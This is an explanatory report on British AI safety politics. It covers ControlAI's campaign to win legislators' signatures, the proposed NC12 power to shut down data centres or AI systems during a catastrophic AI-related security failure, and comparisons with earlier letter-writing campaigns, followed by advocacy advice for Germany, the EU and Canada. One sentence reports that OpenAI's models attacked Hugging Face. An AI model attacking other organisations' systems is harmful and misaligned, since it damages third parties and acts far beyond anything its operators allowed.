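Britain had no law setting safety requirements for frontier developers. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

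The case for this order is that most leading developers are based abroad and Britain alone cannot set rules for the world. But principles do not bind a company until governments turn them into law, and G20 members may take years to agree on anything specific. A constituent who wants binding rules could ask their MP to find out whether the government will publish a draft bill during the talks.

The closest thing to AI legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. It also gives ministers emergency powers to direct regulated organizations when national security is at risk. According to Westminster Brief, the Conservative spokesman in the Lords, the Earl of Effingham, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the bill.

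Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers then tabled their own amendment to the bill on 19 October, to help them learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give officials very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The amendment's effect depends largely on detailed regulations, which ministers plan to write after consulting industry. The Commons was voting on the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

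### How ControlAI recruited parliamentarians

ControlAI, which offers the contact tools described earlier, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Its British campaign began with almost no contacts in Parliament. Staff emailed legislators who had never heard of the group, followed up repeatedly and offered a briefing of about 45 minutes.

At the briefings, García Martínez showed legislators the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. She also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. She then asked each legislator to sign a four-sentence statement. It mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding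 regulation for the most powerful systems.

Parliamentary staff and several MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. In May 2025, about one in three of the legislators she had met had signed. A year later, ControlAI put the rate at about one in two. News about deepfakes and rapid progress in AI probably also helped.

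One legislator interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now suggests a next step much earlier in the conversation. Constituents can do the same at an MP's surgery.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The assessment also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium on superintelligence. Ministers had to state the government's position, but neither debate changed the law.

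### What became of amendment NC12

The campaign came closest to changing the law with New Clause 12 (NC12), a proposed addition to the cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it in March 2026. Eleven other MPs added their names: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* was a British counterpart to the AI Kill Switch Act. It would have allowed ministers to create a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if an AI-related security failure posed a catastrophic risk. It included several safeguards that the American bill lacks. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The High Court could have cancelled an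 order or awarded compensation. Data centres would also have had to practise for a shutdown.

The clause said that regulations "may" create the power, so a reluctant minister could have left it unused. It also applied to data centres regulated in Britain, so it would have done little about a model running on servers in Virginia. When peers called for a similar power in September, Kelly (2026) reported a related objection in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

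MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote, so it failed, but he asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already allowed the government to direct regulated organizations on national security grounds, and that this could include making one stop using an AI model and isolate it (Hansard, 2026).

Sobel's proposal would almost certainly have lost a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three other proposals that opposition parties or backbenchers forced to a vote that day. The government defeated all of them, by margins of between 84 and 178 votes. By avoiding a defeat, Sobel kept the chance to work with ministers, and he got Narayan to describe on the record how the existing power might apply to AI.

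The existing power Narayan cited does not fully replace NC12. It applies to regulated organizations and their networks, while NC12 would have required data centres to prepare for a shutdown and the government to report on superintelligence every six months. The government's October amendment came closer to Sobel's position, but OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and that attack may explain the change better than NC12 does.

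Sobel later introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private member's bills very rarely become law.

### How much the campaign achieved

The assessment calls ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most efficient its authors found in recent British politics, and recommends giving the group more money. It also discloses a conflict of interest. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Many of the figures also come from ControlAI.

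The one-in-two signing rate is impressive for such a strongly worded statement, but it covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting, and those who ignored the emails were probably less sympathetic. The rate also leaves out people who signed without being briefed.

The comparison with other campaigns depends on which legislators count. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, who cannot vote in the Commons. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering picture:

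| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per month | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | A statement on AI risk and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 192 | About 5½ years | About 3 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 | About 12 months | About 7 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
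| Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 | 3½ years | About 10 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour, which had one or two people working on Parliament compared with ControlAI's three. ControlAI's task was harder in one respect, since few MPs had heard of superintelligence, whereas Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began. The assessment also dates ControlAI's campaign from December 2024, which may be too late, since García Martínez says the first briefings took place that September.

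Signatures from MPs also don't guarantee a law. MPs shelved Zero Hour's bill in January 2025 despite its many supporters. The 46 or so MPs who signed ControlAI's statement make up about 7% of the Commons. The statement asks for binding regulation but doesn't mention a ban, so constituents can't assume that an MP who signed it supports Sobel's later bill.

#### What constituents' emails added

ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. The group credits them directly with about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took five minutes, volunteers spent roughly 80 to 170 hours per signature. If ControlAI's three British advisers worked full-time for 16 months, they spent about 65 hours on each of the other signatures.

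This comparison probably undervalues the emails. García Martínez says messages from constituents made the issue more prominent and MPs more willing to engage, so some emails may have led to a briefing and later a signature. Unlike in the New Hampshire study, nobody randomly chose which MPs would get emails, so even the estimate of 5 to 10 is a judgement by the group that ran the campaign.

The American totals are much larger. ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, according to Andrea (2026), who testified for the group in Canada. That is about five messages per person, partly because each American has several legislators to write to. By early June 2026, ControlAI's page about its American work listed more than 195,000 messages and over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their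 staff.

Neither of those totals shows whether any member changed position. Under the model in *Writing Your Representatives*, 195,000 messages would have about a 10% chance of changing the result of one vote in Congress, but Congress has not voted on superintelligence.

#### Industry's access to ministers

AI companies concentrated on ministers, who decide what goes into government bills. Government records show at least 530 AI-related meetings from October 2024 to December 2025 between ministers and companies or other groups that the assessment counts as pro-AI. ControlAI had about one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the science and technology department, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

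Ministers also meet companies about investment, jobs and buying software for the health service, so the 530 meetings are not evidence of 530 attempts to block safety rules. ControlAI, for its part, chose to focus on backbenchers. But the imbalance matters more in Britain than it would in Congress, because a minister can usually rely on a majority to reject a backbencher's amendment. An MP who has signed ControlAI's statement could help by asking the minister to meet safety researchers too.

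### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the best-known British example of a letter-writing campaign that preceded a major law. It began in May 2005 with a demand for legally binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations joined a wider climate coalition. In the end, 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can support but the Commons rarely debates. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

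The letters were only one part of this. Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff, and the public already broadly accepted that climate change was a problem. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, also called for a climate bill in 2006, so ministers could introduce one without giving their main rivals an easy line of attack. An influential government review of the economics of climate change came out that October. Nobody can say how much the letters added, but the government would have found it harder to ignore a demand that nearly two-thirds of MPs had endorsed.

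ControlAI had roughly a twentieth as many British emails as The Big Ask and about a ninth as many MPs. Its supporters would probably gain more from finding allies than from sending the same emails again. Hospitals, insurers and trade unions could each support a specific rule, such as incident reporting, without having to agree about the risk of extinction. The Big Ask also kept to one legislative request that the government could grant.

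### Germany

German voters can write to the member who won their constituency, if that person took a seat, and to members elected from party lists in their state. Party discipline is strong in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and the EU's AI Act already sets the main duties for frontier developers, so a member can often do more by asking the government what it supports in Brussels or how it enforces the act in Germany.

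*Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, an online guide, recommends Abgeordnetenwatch, an independent website where anyone can ask a member of the Bundestag a public question. The question can have up to 200 characters, and a supporting message up to 1,000. A suitable question, written in German, would be "Will you ask the federal government to support yearly outside audits of the most capable AI models when the EU next revises the AI Act?"

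Other voters can see the question and any answer, so a vague reply is more awkward than it would be in a private letter. Because the exchange is public, constituents should leave out personal details. Someone who wants to discuss a problem at work can email or phone the member's office instead. The guide also suggests writing to the Bundestag's Committee on Digitalisation and State Modernisation, which handles AI policy. A petition to the Bundestag that gets 30,000 signatures within six weeks normally leads to a public hearing.

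### The European Parliament

EU citizens usually have several members of the European Parliament, or MEPs, because countries elect them from lists. Germany, for example, is a single constituency with 96 seats. The Parliament's website lists members by country, and the German site Abgeordnetenwatch also accepts questions to MEPs. An MEP on the internal market or civil liberties committee is a sensible first contact, because those committees led the Parliament's work on the AI Act.

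MEPs can amend and vote on EU laws, but normally only the European Commission can propose them, so it is a mistake to ask an MEP to "introduce a bill". MEPs can also put written questions to the Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A constituent could suggest asking how many serious incidents companies have reported and whether the Commission has opened any investigations. A constituent who opposes stricter rules could suggest asking what compliance has cost smaller firms.

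Any EU citizen or resident can also petition the European Parliament, alone or with others. A European citizens' initiative needs a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. The Commission must respond to an initiative that meets these requirements, but it can refuse to propose a law.

### Canada

Canada's system is similar to Britain's. Each district, or riding, elects one MP, party discipline is strong, and the government controls most of the legislative agenda. Voters can find their MP by postal code on the House of Commons website and mail letters to the MP in Ottawa without paying postage. An earlier government's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

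Parliamentary committees are a good way for citizens to raise AI safety with legislators. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the group says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where witnesses included Max Tegmark and two people from ControlAI. A constituent can ask an MP on the relevant committee to propose a study or invite a particular witness. Once a study begins, the public can usually submit short written briefs, which suit people with evidence from their own work.

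Getting a formal reply to a petition is also much easier in Canada than in Britain. An electronic petition needs 500 valid signatures and an MP willing to authorize it. Once an MP presents it in the House, the government has 45 days to respond.
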